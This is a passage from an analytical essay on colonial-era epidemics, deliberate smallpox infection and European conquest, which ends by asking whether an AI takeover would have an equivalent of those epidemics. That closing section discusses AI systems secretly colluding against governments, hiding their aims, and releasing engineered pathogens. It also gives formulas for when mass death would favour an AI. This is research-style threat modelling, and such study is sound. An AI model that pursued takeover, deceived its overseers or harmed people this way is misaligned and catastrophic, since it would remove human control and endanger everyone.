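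On 24 June two Delaware leaders, Turtle's Heart and Mamaltee, came to urge the British to leave while they still could. Ecuyer refused. The visitors asked for food and liquor for the journey home, and the British added two blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital. William Trent, the trader who commanded the fort's militia, recorded the gift in his journal (*William Trent's Journal, 1763*) and wrote, "I hope it will have the desired effect."

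Trent's company then billed the army for replacing the items. The invoice lists two blankets at £2 and two handkerchiefs at 13 shillings and sixpence, and gives the purpose as "to Convey the Smallpox to the Indians". Ecuyer certified the invoice, and General Thomas Gage, who became commander in chief in North America later that year, approved the payment.

It is less clear who had the idea. In *Did Colonists Give Infected Blankets to Native Americans as Biological Warfare?*, Kiger (2018) names Trent as the probable culprit. But according to the company's account, Ecuyer ordered the goods. Wheelis also points out that Trent's journal mentions only one handkerchief, so Trent may have learned the details afterwards. Ecuyer left the gift out of his official report of the meeting, and Wheelis suspects that he considered hiding it.

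Sir Jeffery Amherst, Gage's predecessor, is the person most often linked to the story, but no surviving document connects him with the gift. Around 7 July, two weeks after the gift, he wrote to Colonel Henry Bouquet, who was leading reinforcements to the fort: "Could it not be contrived to Send the Small Pox among those Disaffected Tribes". Bouquet replied on 13 July that he would try to do it with blankets. Amherst approved, and urged him to use any other method that could "Extirpate this Execreble Race". Neither man seems to have known that the garrison had already acted, and there is no evidence that Bouquet carried out the plan.

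The letters prove that Amherst, the commander in chief, wanted to spread smallpox, but they do not show that he ordered the gift in June or that anyone fell ill because of it. *Jeffrey Amherst and Smallpox Blankets*, a University of Massachusetts web page that reproduces the letters, nevertheless claims that they remove all doubt about the stories.

### Did the gift start an epidemic?

Smallpox did spread among the peoples of the Ohio Valley. Gershom Hicks, who escaped from captivity among the Shawnee and Delaware in April 1764, testified that it had been raging since the previous spring and had killed 30 or 40 Mingo, as many Delaware and some Shawnee. In 1765 a Delaware leader reported that the Shawnee had lost 149 men in three months to a sickness he did not name, and many more people to smallpox the following summer.

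If by "last spring" Hicks meant the weeks before 24 June, the blankets did not start the epidemic. Fenn, in a 2000 article, thinks this reads too much into his words, since he had been a captive only since May and might have counted June as spring. Wheelis adds that British traders travelled widely among these peoples and would have noticed smallpox before the war began in May. Even if both are right, warriors had been raiding settlements for several weeks before the gift and could have caught smallpox there. Another captive, 15-year-old John M'Cullough, said the disease took hold after an attack on settlers in central Pennsylvania who were sick with it.

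The historian Philip Ranlet doubts that the blankets infected anyone. He told Kiger that the infection on them was apparently old, that the fort had caught smallpox from Native people, and that everyone susceptible had already had it. This last claim is hard to accept, because Hicks said the epidemic was continuing in April 1764, and a Virginia officer reported that the Shawnee were dying fast that September. Ranlet also argues that Trent would have boasted in his journal if the scheme had worked. But Trent was under siege and could not easily have learned what was happening in Delaware villages.

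A later meeting is better evidence for Ranlet's view. Turtle's Heart and Mamaltee came back to talk to the British on 22 July, four weeks after receiving the gift. If they had caught smallpox from it straight away, they would probably still have had scabs or fresh scars, and Trent, who recorded the visit, mentioned none. However, they may have been immune or have given the blankets to someone else.

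The gift also came too late to affect the siege much. Anyone infected on 24 June would have fallen ill in early July, and the people they infected would have fallen ill later that month. On 1 August most of the besiegers left to attack Bouquet's column, and he defeated them a few days later. An epidemic could have weakened the Shawnee and Delaware in 1764, but nobody at the fort could have planned for that.

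The surviving evidence supports Wheelis's conclusion that the attempt is indisputable but its effect is impossible to determine, and that the gift was probably at most one of several sources of infection.

### How accepted was it?

Fenn argues that deliberate infection may have been more common in the eighteenth century than historians have assumed. She points out that within about two weeks, a single outbreak prompted two apparently independent plans to spread the disease. This suggests that the idea came readily to British officers, but it is weaker evidence of how often they acted on it, because both plans came from the same army during the same crisis.

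Fenn also argues that the customs of war left room for such acts. The standard legal works, by Hugo Grotius (1625) and Emmerich de Vattel (1758), prohibited poison, and she thinks the ban would have covered disease. But these protections did not extend to rebels or peoples whom Europeans called savage. Vattel held that nations could unite to exterminate such peoples. Kelton, the historian of the Cherokee and the Southeast, told Kiger that using smallpox violated "civilized notions of war" even at the time.

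British officers seem to have been divided over deliberately infecting enemies of European descent. In 1777 Major Robert Donkin published a book in New York that proposed infecting the American rebels with smallpox. Someone cut the passage out of all but three of the known copies, either because it was offensive or because it would have helped American propaganda.

Americans made many accusations of deliberate infection during the Revolutionary War. In December 1775 deserters told George Washington that the British were inoculating refugees and sending them out of besieged Boston to infect his army. He did not believe it until smallpox appeared among the refugees a week later. But the disease was already rampant in the city, so some refugees would have carried it whatever the British intended. One refugee, a servant, did swear that his master had ordered him onto a crowded boat while he was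 infectious.

That winter smallpox ruined the American army besieging Quebec, and Thomas Jefferson was among those who believed that the British commander, Sir Guy Carleton, had sent it. Fenn thinks the soldiers would probably have caught it anyway from people living outside the walls. She also notes that Carleton treated sick American prisoners humanely.

The best evidence of deliberate infection after Fort Pitt comes from Virginia in 1781. More than 700 Black refugees with smallpox had reached the British at Portsmouth, where General Alexander Leslie wrote to his superior, Lord Cornwallis, "I shall distribute them about the Rebell Plantations." Fenn calls this a plan for biological warfare. Leslie may also have wanted to get rid of people he could no longer feed, and he does not give his reason in the lines she quotes. But he chose to send them to enemy plantations and must have known they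 could infect the people there.

### Accusations and silence

Accusations of deliberate infection are poor evidence of how common it was. Wheelis expects many of them to be false, because war and first contact spread disease even when no one intends it, and also make people suspect their enemies. The Potawatomi believed that the English had given them smallpox in 1757. The more likely source is an attack that year on British prisoners leaving Fort William Henry, many of whom had the disease. An Ottawa tradition recorded in the nineteenth century traces another outbreak to a tin box sold at Montreal, but the French held Montreal at the time and had no reason to infect their allies.

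Some traders invited suspicion of deliberate infection. In 1811 Duncan McDougall, fearing an attack on Fort Astoria at the mouth of the Columbia River, told Chinook chiefs that he kept smallpox in a bottle and could release it. No attack came, but if a natural epidemic had followed his threat, the Chinook would have had good reason to blame him.

The account of the Pawnee case of 1831 is more detailed than most, but at least part of it must be wrong. Traders on the route to Santa Fe allegedly gave infected goods to a Pawnee war party. The missionary Isaac McCoy relied on the testimony of one of the traders' employees, apparently in an affidavit that has since disappeared. He wrote that half the tribe died within days of the war party's return. But smallpox symptoms take more than a week to appear, so people at home could not have caught it from the returning men and died that quickly.

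The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss reported that landowners in Brazil had left smallpox patients' clothes for Indigenous people to find. He told Wheelis that the landowners' descendants had described this candidly but wished to remain anonymous.

Wheelis presumes that deliberate attempts were rare. Fenn replies that people could easily deny having spread smallpox, so those responsible may not have left written records. This is hard to reconcile with her argument that officers considered such acts legitimate, since they would then have had little reason to hide them, and more invoices like Trent's should exist. Still, historians found that invoice only in the 1950s, so others may be undiscovered or lost.

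Even if Fenn is right about the eighteenth century, deliberate infection cannot explain most of the population collapse. Koch and colleagues estimate that the Americas had already lost about 90 percent of their people by 1600, and Wheelis found no evidence that Europeans in North America used disease as a weapon before the late eighteenth century.

### The steamboat of 1837

In June 1837 the American Fur Company steamboat *St. Peter's* brought smallpox up the Missouri River to Fort Clark, a trading post in what is now North Dakota. The Mandan, who lived beside the post, numbered roughly 1,600 to 2,000. Estimates of the number of survivors range from about 100 to 300, which implies a loss of 80 to 95 percent. Some survivors joined neighbouring peoples, so the lowest counts may miss them.

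Lack of immunity explains why so many Mandan fell ill. The region's last great epidemic had been in the early 1780s, so hardly anyone under 55 would have had smallpox before. But lack of immunity does not explain why so many of the sick died. The Mandan had gone hungry the previous winter, when hostile Sioux made it dangerous to hunt buffalo, and rats from earlier boats had been eating their stored corn. With almost everyone sick at once, few people could bring food or water. Witnesses also described suicides among the Plains peoples during smallpox epidemics.

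The claim that the US Army spread smallpox among the Plains peoples with infected blankets is much older than the controversy over Ward Churchill. The University of Massachusetts page quotes an archaeologist who repeated it in 1987, citing a book from 1945. Churchill, a professor of ethnic studies at the University of Colorado, wrote more specifically that the army had taken blankets from a military infirmary in St. Louis and given them to the Mandan at Fort Clark.

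But Fort Clark belonged to the fur company and had no army garrison. The demographer Russell Thornton, whom Churchill cited, had attributed the epidemic to the steamboat. In 2006 a university committee found that Churchill had misrepresented his sources and invented details, and the university dismissed him the following year for this and other research misconduct.

Many Mandan blamed the traders at the time, and they had grounds to. Wheelis calls the steamboat's captain grossly negligent because he did not quarantine his crew and passengers. A quarantine would have been costly, since the boat carried the company's trade goods for the year. But the company depended on the peoples of the upper Missouri as suppliers and customers, so it had a strong commercial reason to want them alive.

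### Vaccination and the people it missed

Governments and traders also tried to protect Indigenous people from smallpox. In 1803 the Spanish Crown sent an expedition to take the new vaccine to its American colonies. When the epidemic of 1837 moved north, Hudson's Bay Company traders vaccinated many people on the Canadian plains, which helped to contain it. The company needed these people as hunters and trappers, so vaccinating them was also in its own interest.

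In the United States, McCoy used the Pawnee epidemic to persuade the government to vaccinate the western peoples, and in 1832 Congress passed a law providing $12,000 for this purpose. Wheelis says the programme began promptly but failed because officials spread too little money across too long a frontier, though the law gave later campaigns a legal basis. A history of the Indian Health Service, quoted on the University of Massachusetts page, suggests that Congress probably cared more about protecting soldiers than about helping Indigenous people.

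The programme did not reach the Mandan. Lewis Cass, the secretary of war, instructed the agent on the Missouri that no surgeon should go further upriver than the Mandan, and preferably no further than the Arikara, who lived downstream of them. A single visit by a surgeon before the *St. Peter's* arrived five years later could have saved many of the Mandan. Cass could not have foreseen that voyage, but he knew that vaccination worked and that boats were going up the river.

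### Gaining from an epidemic without controlling it

These cases involve different kinds of responsibility. Ecuyer meant to infect people. The captain of the *St. Peter's* probably did not, but he failed to take an obvious precaution. Cass withheld protection that his government could have offered. None of them is excused by Sowell's argument, which Jones reports, that the "unwitting" spread of disease is morally neutral.

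None of them controlled what followed, and smallpox could also harm the side accused of spreading it. In 1775 Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, offered freedom to enslaved people who would fight the rebels, and about 800 joined him. A newspaper accused him of sending infected men ashore to start an epidemic. But the disease reduced his regiment to 150 fit men, because most of the recruits had never had it. Dunmore wrote that without smallpox he would have had 2,000 men and could have marched into the heart of the colony.

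Colonists could nevertheless gain a great deal from epidemics they had not planned. In 1752 the acting governor of French Canada wished that smallpox would spread among peoples who were changing sides, since it would be "fully as good as an army". There is no evidence that he acted on this wish. In 1634 John Winthrop, the governor of Massachusetts, wrote that smallpox had killed nearly all the Native people nearby and that God had thereby "cleared our title to what we possess". His colony kept the land, though he had not started the epidemic and could not have directed it.

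Deliberate attempts therefore appear to have been rare. The one at Fort Pitt is certain, one in Virginia in 1781 is probable, and a few others are possible. Colonists more often made epidemics deadlier by other means. Kelton told Kiger that British forces made Native people far more vulnerable to disease by burning their homes and cutting down their corn than by giving them infected blankets.

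## European expansion where disease gave no advantage

In the Americas, Australia and the Pacific, Europeans almost always had the advantage in acquired immunity, so those regions can't show what Europeans would have achieved without it. Asia and tropical Africa are a useful comparison because people there had lived with smallpox for centuries and often coped better with the local fevers than European newcomers did.

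### Afonso de Albuquerque's ports

Afonso de Albuquerque governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515. He aimed to hold the harbours and straits that the spice trade used. He seized Goa, on India's west coast, early in 1510, lost it within months to the sultan of Bijapur, and retook it in November. In 1511 he captured Malacca, on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. In 1515 he gained control of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, where the local king stayed on as a Portuguese vassal.

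He also had serious failures. In 1510 he attacked the Indian port of Calicut, where his force was routed and he was nearly killed. His first attempt to hold Hormuz collapsed when several of his captains deserted. In 1513 he attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, but the scaling ladders broke under his men and he withdrew. Portugal never closed the Red Sea, and by the middle of the century merchants were again shipping large amounts of spice through it to Egypt. Kokotajlo is therefore too generous in saying that Afonso had succeeded by 1513.

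Epidemics don't explain Afonso's victories. Local help explains some of them, since a Hindu corsair urged him to attack Goa and fought beside him, and Chinese merchants lent him vessels at Malacca. Sea power explains more of them. The historian J. R. McNeill (1999) points out in *Ecology, Epidemics and Empires* that strongholds around the Indian Ocean were too far from Europe for relief to arrive in time, so besiegers who commanded the sea often won. The same advantage later helped the Dutch against the Portuguese, from whom they took Malacca in 1641.

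Holding a port is much easier than ruling an empire. A garrison could live on customs duties and sales of the passes that Portugal forced merchant ships to buy, and a fleet could supply or evacuate it. The garrison did not have to tax millions of farmers or control the roads between their villages. The sultan of Malacca escaped when he lost his city, and his family founded a new state nearby that attacked the Portuguese for decades. Afonso's campaigns are good evidence that about a thousand Europeans could take a large city without help from disease, but weak evidence that so few could have ruled the country behind it.

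### India

The English East India Company, a trading company with its own army, did come to rule a large country. It had traded in India for about 150 years before governing much territory there. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. Clive had secretly promised the throne to one of the ruler's generals, and much of the opposing army stood aside. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

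The company used this money to hire more Indian soldiers and conquer more territory. By 1818 it had defeated the Marathas, its main rivals, and in 1849 it annexed the Punjab. Discover's *Biology determines what language you speak* compares the company's Indian armies with the allies who did much of the fighting for Spain in Mexico and the Philippines.

Disease did not favour the British in India. In a roundtable on J. R. McNeill's book *Mosquito Empires*, the historian Richard Tucker recalls a saying that anyone who survived three monsoons could hope to retire home in comfort (Hamblin, Brady and colleagues (2011), *Roundtable Review of Mosquito Empires*). He had visited a British cemetery in the hills, where a startling proportion of the graves belonged to young officers.

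Famines killed millions of Indians under East India Company rule, beginning with the Bengal famine of 1769–70, but India had no lasting population collapse. It had nearly 300 million people by 1901, and fewer than one in a thousand was British.

India is therefore a better example of a small group taking over a large society without an epidemic than Afonso's ports are. But the takeover was gradual, and the Mughal Empire had been breaking up for half a century before Plassey. The company's army also grew much larger during the takeover, because Indian taxpayers paid for it.

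### Tropical Africa before and after quinine

In tropical Africa, disease strongly favoured the inhabitants. The Portuguese reached the West African coast in the fifteenth century, but Europeans conquered most of the interior only in the last decades of the nineteenth. The historian Philip Curtin wrote in *The White Man's Grave* that, in the late eighteenth century, between 300 and 700 of every thousand European newcomers to the coast died within a year. Among those who survived, perhaps 80 to 120 per thousand died each year after that.

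Records of British troops on the coast from 1819 to 1836 give annual death rates of 483 per thousand for enlisted men and 209 for officers. At the enlisted men's rate, keeping 1,000 soldiers there for ten years would have required 4,830 replacements. Enlisted men may have died at a higher rate partly because some were convicts, whom the army sent to serve there in place of other punishments.

Malaria and yellow fever were the main killers. Almost everyone who lived in West Africa for a year was bitten by a mosquito carrying malaria. African children caught malaria soon after birth and many died, but the survivors had partial immunity that lasted as long as they kept being reinfected. Yellow fever is usually mild in children and leaves lifelong immunity. *Disease and Empire by Philip D. Curtin (Book Review)*, a 2021 blog post, reports from Curtin's research that fevers killed 41 percent of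 British soldiers in Sierra Leone each year between 1816 and 1837, while the death rate of local African troops was 0.2 percent.

Curtin attributes this difference overwhelmingly to acquired immunity. The sickle cell trait can't fully explain it, because the trait is common among some West African peoples and fairly rare among others. Britain and France sent soldiers of African descent from the Caribbean to West Africa, expecting them to be immune, but the blog post reports that they died too. Like Iceland's smallpox epidemic, their deaths suggest that where people grew up mattered more than their ancestry.

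The fevers made European settlement in West Africa almost impossible. In April 1792, 269 colonists left England for the island of Bulama, off the West African coast, and by November 1793 all but nine had died or deserted. In 1841 the British government sent steamers up the Niger with chemical filters to purify the air. The filters did not stop the mosquitoes that carried the fevers, and 35 percent of the Europeans who went to Africa on the expedition died there.

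Doctors' treatments had been making patients sicker. They took 20 to 50 ounces of blood at the start of a fever, and sometimes more than 100 in total, from patients who had about 180. They also gave large doses of calomel, a mercury compound that worsened the dehydration malaria caused. Naval and colonial surgeons on the coast gradually abandoned both treatments, mostly by the end of the 1840s.

In the same decade doctors began to use quinine, a drug extracted from cinchona bark, to prevent malaria as well as treat it. Sailors had sometimes taken the bark in wine, but too little and too irregularly to protect them. A surgeon on the Niger expedition, T. R. H. Thomson, tested larger doses on himself and found that six to ten grains a day gave the best protection. He stayed well in Africa and fell ill with malaria after he went home and stopped taking quinine. In 1854 another expedition went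 up the Niger with quinine and returned without a death.

Annual death rates among officials on shore in 1881–97 were 76 per thousand in the Gold Coast and 53 in Lagos. These rates were 64 to 75 percent lower than those of army officers in 1819–36. Curtin calls the medical reforms a "permissive factor" in the later conquest of Africa, meaning they made it easier without causing it.

His later research makes even this role look smaller. In *Disease and Empire*, Curtin (1998) found that the death rates of European soldiers fell by nearly 90 percent between 1815 and 1914, but mainly in barracks. Soldiers on campaign in the tropics kept dying of disease at rates as high as before. France conquered Madagascar after invading in 1895, even though it provided so little medical care that disease killed 300 men per thousand. The blog post quotes Curtin's conclusion that the conquest of Africa did more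 for tropical medicine than tropical medicine did for the conquest.

Medicine therefore can't fully explain why the conquest came so late. New weapons mattered a great deal, as the Boers of South Africa showed. They had modern rifles, and Britain had to send over half a million men to defeat them, though they never had more than 50,000 in the field. Competition between European states also mattered a great deal. Before the 1880s Europeans had less reason to invade, since African rulers and merchants sold them what they wanted at the coast.

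This complicates Barnett's argument that Africans' immunity kept the continent independent until Europeans had quinine. Disease caused heavy losses among invaders and prevented settlement, but a determined government with better weapons could accept those losses and still conquer.

### Yellow fever in the Caribbean

In the Caribbean, colonization reversed the disease asymmetry. Sugar planters began importing enslaved Africans in large numbers in the 1640s, and the ships brought yellow fever and probably more of the mosquitoes that spread it. These mosquitoes breed in small containers of water. J. R. McNeill explains that a large plantation used tens of thousands of clay pots to drain molasses from sugar, and that the pots sat empty for most of the year and collected rain.

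The first clear epidemic began in 1647 and killed perhaps 20 to 30 percent of local populations. After that, people who had grown up in the region were often immune, as were most Africans. J. R. McNeill thinks people of West African descent also inherited some resistance, though he acknowledges nobody has found a mechanism. Herd immunity also protected others, since a mosquito that bit only immune people soon died without passing on the virus.

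Armies fresh from Europe had neither kind of protection. In 1655 about 7,000 English troops took Jamaica from Spain within a week, and 47 percent of them were dead by November. More than 50 attempted invasions followed in the tropical Americas, and very few succeeded. Local troops behind good walls usually had to hold out only three to six weeks before disease ruined the besiegers. In 1741 the British admiral Edward Vernon failed to take Cartagena, in what is now Colombia. He lost about three-quarters of his men in two years, fewer than 1,000 of them in combat.

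Havana was an exception. It surrendered to the British in 1762 after a nine-week siege, just as yellow fever took hold among the British troops. Soon 41 percent of them were dead and another 37 percent were ill. Lisa Brady, another contributor to the roundtable, notes that an unusually dry summer had delayed the epidemic and that fresh troops arrived from North America in time.

The French suffered their greatest disaster in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where enslaved people had rebelled in 1791 and won their freedom. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army under his brother-in-law, Charles Leclerc, to retake control from Toussaint Louverture, the Black general who governed the colony. The historian Philippe Girard calculates that the expedition's fleet made up two-thirds of the French navy.

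At first the French were winning. Toussaint surrendered that spring, and his generals Jean-Jacques Dessalines and Henry Christophe joined the French. But yellow fever was already ravaging their army by the end of April, according to a Montana State University web page.

Estimates of the French losses differ:

- J. R. McNeill puts the deaths at 40,000 over 11 months and says that almost none of the original 25,000 men returned.
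- A French history that he cites in a note gives 54,000 lost and 8,000 survivors, a loss of 87 percent.
- *Global impact of parasitic infections and the importance of parasite control*, a medical review, gives 24,000 losses among 34,000 men in less than a year, or 71 percent, with another 7,000 severely ill.

The totals probably differ partly because they count reinforcements differently, but each implies that most of the army was lost.

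Toussaint and Dessalines had expected this. Dessalines told his followers that the French would do well at first, but "soon they will fall ill and die like flies". Neither man could start or direct an epidemic, but both knew that the rainy season would bring one, so they could avoid decisive battles until then. A commander can therefore plan around a force multiplier he does not control if it is predictable. Cortés, by contrast, did not foresee the smallpox epidemic of 1520.

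Yellow fever was only one reason the French lost. Island Luminous, an online history of Haiti, recounts that France restored slavery in Guadeloupe in May 1802, which made its intentions clear. After Leclerc died of yellow fever in November, the brutality of his successor, Rochambeau, helped unite the Black and mixed-race troops against France. Renewed war with Britain then cut off French reinforcements.

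Paul Sutter makes a related criticism in the roundtable. J. R. McNeill asks how disease shaped the region's wars, and Sutter suspects that McNeill would have had to give other causes more weight if he had asked why the Haitian Revolution succeeded. McNeill makes the fairly modest claim that the fevers did not determine who won but "governed the probabilities of success and failure". In Saint-Domingue both the epidemic and the threat of slavery may have been necessary for the French defeat. A healthy French army might have crushed the revolt, and without the threat of slavery Dessalines might have stayed on the French side.

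### The Philippines

The Philippines were an intermediate case between Asia and the Americas. Spain began its conquest in 1565 and founded Manila as its capital in 1571. Filipinos had already been exposed to smallpox and malaria. Newson, the geographer who compared population losses across Spanish America, wrote a book on the islands that disputes historians' long-held view that the Filipino population stayed fairly stable under Spanish rule.

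Gazul (2012), in *Linda A. Newson, Conquest and Pestilence in the Early Spanish Philippines*, summarizes Newson's figures for population decline between 1565 and 1600. The population fell by 35 percent on Luzon, the largest island, and by 42 percent in the Visayas, the central islands, or 1.2 to 1.5 percent a year. Losses ranged from 21 percent on Cebu to 62 percent on Bohol. According to the publisher's summary of Newson's *Conquest and pestilence in the early Spanish Philippines*, the combined population was 1.57 million in 1565 and may have fallen by two-thirds by the mid-seventeenth century.

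Earlier exposure gave only partial protection because, as in Iceland, the population was too small and scattered to keep diseases circulating constantly. Smallpox epidemics struck in 1574, 1591 and 1595. But the conquest was also violent. In the following century, wars with the Dutch and raids by Muslim Filipinos from the south killed or displaced many more people. Newson's figures therefore don't show how much of the decline disease caused.

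The Philippine population never fell by the 90 percent that Gazul reports for New Spain, and by 1800 it had regained its 1565 level. Likely reasons include Filipinos' earlier exposure to disease and the small number of colonists. In 1588 only about 700 Spaniards lived in the islands, 150 of them clergy.

Those few Spaniards still came to rule most of the lowlands. They took Manila three years before the smallpox epidemic of 1574, so that epidemic cannot explain their first successes. But they faced many small communities rather than a large state, and the Muslim sultanates in the south resisted them for about three centuries.

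### Comparing the regions

The table sets these regions beside three where disease clearly favoured Europeans.

| Region | Whom disease favoured | Time to political control | Indigenous population loss | Did settlers become the majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | Europeans | 2 years | About 90% | No |
| Australia | Europeans | More than a century for the whole continent | 41–95% by 1861 | Yes |
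| Hawaii | Europeans and Americans | 115 years | 80–95% by 1896 | Newcomers did, mostly imported workers |
| Afonso's ports | Local people, slightly | Months to years for each port | No known collapse | No |
| India | Local people | About 60 years from Plassey to dominance | Severe famines, no lasting collapse | No |
| Tropical Africa | Local people, strongly | About 400 years after the first contact | Severe in some regions, no general collapse | No |
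| Caribbean after 1655 | Local defenders | Most invasions failed | Most had died earlier | No, Africans and their descendants did |
| Philippines | Spaniards, somewhat | 6 years to Manila, decades for most lowlands | 35–42% by 1600, perhaps two-thirds by 1650 | No |

Europeans conquered India without an advantage from disease, and much of tropical Africa despite a disadvantage. The Dutch also kept fighting in Aceh, on Sumatra, although infectious disease was the main cause of death among their soldiers (*Disease Mortality during Dutch and American Colonial Counter-Insurgency Operations in Southeast Asia*). Conquest therefore did not require disease to favour the invaders. But settlers rarely replaced a large population that had not first collapsed, and they did not do so in any of the five regions in the lower part of the table.

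Simple arithmetic helps explain why. If N people live in a country, a share d of them disappears, and S settlers arrive, the settlers become the majority only if:

S > N × (1 − d)

For 2 million settlers to outnumber 10 million original inhabitants, more than 80 percent of the inhabitants would have to disappear. Roughly 50 million Europeans emigrated overseas between 1820 and 1930, and even if all of them had gone to India, they would have been a minority.

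A healthy climate for settlers was not enough to make European settlement last, either. France began conquering Algeria in 1830, and by the 1950s about a million Europeans lived there, roughly a tenth of the population. Nearly all of them left when Algeria became independent in 1962.

The comparison is a less reliable guide to how much disease sped up conquest, because long exposure to epidemic disease usually went with other advantages, as Diamond argued. Indians had acquired immunity to smallpox, but they also had cannon, cavalry and professional armies, and India's slower conquest could be due to any of these. Political structure differed too. The Aztec and Inca empires were centralized, which gave Cortés and Pizarro a ruler to capture, whereas much of Africa had no single government whose defeat would have given Europeans control of a whole region.

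Differences in distance and period also complicate these comparisons. Havana was much closer to Britain than India was, yet the British kept India and returned Havana to Spain within a year. Europeans invaded Africa with steamships and machine guns that Cortés did not have, so their success there in the 1890s does not show that they could have succeeded in the 1520s. Bengal is a closer match for Mexico, because the company took control of its taxes only eight years after Plassey, with a small army and no help from an epidemic. But by then the company had been trading in India for a century and a half, while Cortés had been in Mexico for less than seven months when he seized Moctezuma.

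## Whether AI takeover would have an equivalent of the epidemics

The smallpox epidemic of 1520 helped Cortés and required nothing from him. If an AI system trying to take power had no comparable help, the conquest of Mexico would make its chances look better than they are. Kokotajlo's fallback argument is that an AI could find or create something with a similar effect. Judging this requires knowing which features of the epidemics helped the colonists, because a disaster can kill many people without helping anyone rule the survivors.

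### Five properties of the colonial epidemics

Five properties made the epidemics useful to a conqueror:

- They were mostly unplanned, so he did not need the ability to make or direct a disease.
- They spread by themselves, so the damage did not depend on the size of his force.
- They harmed mainly one side.
- They could arrive before he did, as in New England in 1616.
- They killed leaders and interrupted the food supply, which weakened a society by more than the number of deaths suggests.

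Whether an epidemic is planned affects how much the conquests can tell us about AI. The ability to cause an epidemic deliberately is part of an attacker's own strength, whereas an unplanned epidemic is outside help. Kokotajlo argues that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a much larger society. An AI that could design and release a devastating pathogen would have a very large advantage, so its success would not support his argument.

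The Mexican epidemic of 1520 did not fully have all five properties, so a modern equivalent would not need to either. The table compares that epidemic with four candidates.

| | Unplanned | Self-spreading | Harms mainly one side | Can arrive first | Damages leadership and food supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox in Mexico, 1520 | Yes | Yes | Spared the Spaniards but not their allies | No, it came during the war | Yes |
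| Engineered pathogen | No | Yes | Yes, unless the AI needs human workers | Yes | Yes |
| Self-spreading software | Possibly | Yes, on connected machines | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if it disables power and transport |
| Human conflict | Yes, if the AI only exploits it | Sometimes | Only if it spares the AI's hardware | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual dependence on AI | Yes | Yes, through competition | Yes, in influence rather than lives | Yes | It weakens leaders' control and may leave people unable to afford food |

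### An engineered pathogen

Writers on AI and biological weapons sometimes cite the colonial epidemics. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* opens with a contested estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519–20, then turns to Amherst's wish to infect his enemies in 1763. The two examples differ in the first property because nobody planned the Mexican epidemic.

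In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, the United States and China race to build more capable AI, and both lose control of their systems. In mid-2030 an AI deliberately releases engineered pathogens that kill almost everyone. Software cannot fall ill, so the difference in vulnerability is greater than it was between the Spaniards and the Aztecs. It would also last longer, because survivors of a disease can become immune but would never gain an advantage over an attacker that cannot catch it.

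The pathogens come late in the scenario, however. People's last plausible chance of controlling their future is in December 2027. By 2029 everyone knows that the AI could overpower them, and it kills them a year later because they are in the way of its factories. The pathogens therefore play no part in the conquest, but do what disease did when settlers replaced the original inhabitants. Kokotajlo described this later role of disease in a comment on his 2020 post, suggesting that the east coast of America might look different if 20 times as many people had lived there when colonists began to arrive.

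*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario gives "AI superpowers" to only one side. Defenders with the same powers might detect an outbreak early and develop treatments before it spread. Governments have begun to invest in such defences. Britain recently set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But the objection holds only if the defenders have AI systems they can trust. In *AI 2027* the American and Chinese systems secretly cooperate against both governments, so people have no loyal AI to defend them.

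Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, is more sceptical about pathogens. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes a 2025 study in which he and two colleagues examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it infected, but that causing extinction this way would be extremely difficult. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. None of the extinction scenarios the team examined could happen by accident.

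Extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover. Smallpox probably killed around 30 percent of the people of central Mexico in 1520, and Cortés did not need it to kill more. Vermeer's doubts that a pathogen could kill the last few hundred thousand survivors are therefore weak evidence that it could not help an AI take power. Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, replied to the RAND study that an AI already in control could take its time killing the survivors. This is a reasonable answer on extinction, but it assumes that the AI has already taken over.

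### Would mass death harm the AI too?

The main objection to pathogen scenarios is that an AI needs people to run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines. The colonists of Hispaniola lost the workforce their gold mines depended on, but they could bring in captives from elsewhere. An AI that killed people in a global pandemic would be worse off, because there would be no population elsewhere to replace them. Vermeer's team listed the ability to carry on without people as one of four things an AI would need to cause extinction. The others were having extinction as a goal, controlling the relevant physical systems, and persuading people to help it while hiding what it was doing.

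A simple formula shows how dependence reduces the advantage. Suppose a pandemic kills a share d of humanity, and a share h of the AI's strength depends on human work. If both sides lose strength in proportion to the deaths, the AI's strength relative to humanity's is multiplied by:

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

If half of humanity dies and human strength falls by half, an AI that depends on people for everything gains no relative advantage, because its own strength also halves. An AI that depends on people for half its strength becomes 1.5 times as strong relative to humanity as it was before, and one that does not need them at all becomes twice as strong.

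This calculation probably favours the AI. The loss of a few specialists could stop a chip factory, and a power station may need attention within days. Existing chips would last longer. If 10 percent of the working chips failed each year and none were replaced, half would still work after about six and a half years, provided they had electricity.

The usual reply is that automation could end AI's dependence on humans. In *AI 2027*, factories run by AI produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and most of the robots help build more factories. The AI doesn't kill anyone until this economy can support itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, after it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

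Automation would make killing people with a pandemic more feasible for an AI but less useful as a way to take power. Before automation, a pandemic would cripple the AI by killing the workers it depends on. After full automation, the AI would control most of the world's factories and could probably win without a pandemic. A pathogen could help it win only in between, when it could keep itself running without people but could not yet defeat humanity.

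That interval might be long enough to matter. Suppose the automated economy starts at 1 percent the size of the human one, doubles every year, and becomes self-sufficient at 5 percent. It would reach that point after about two years and four months, and would match the human economy more than four years after that. These numbers are illustrative, and the self-sufficiency threshold is the most uncertain of them because no one has built an economy that runs without people.

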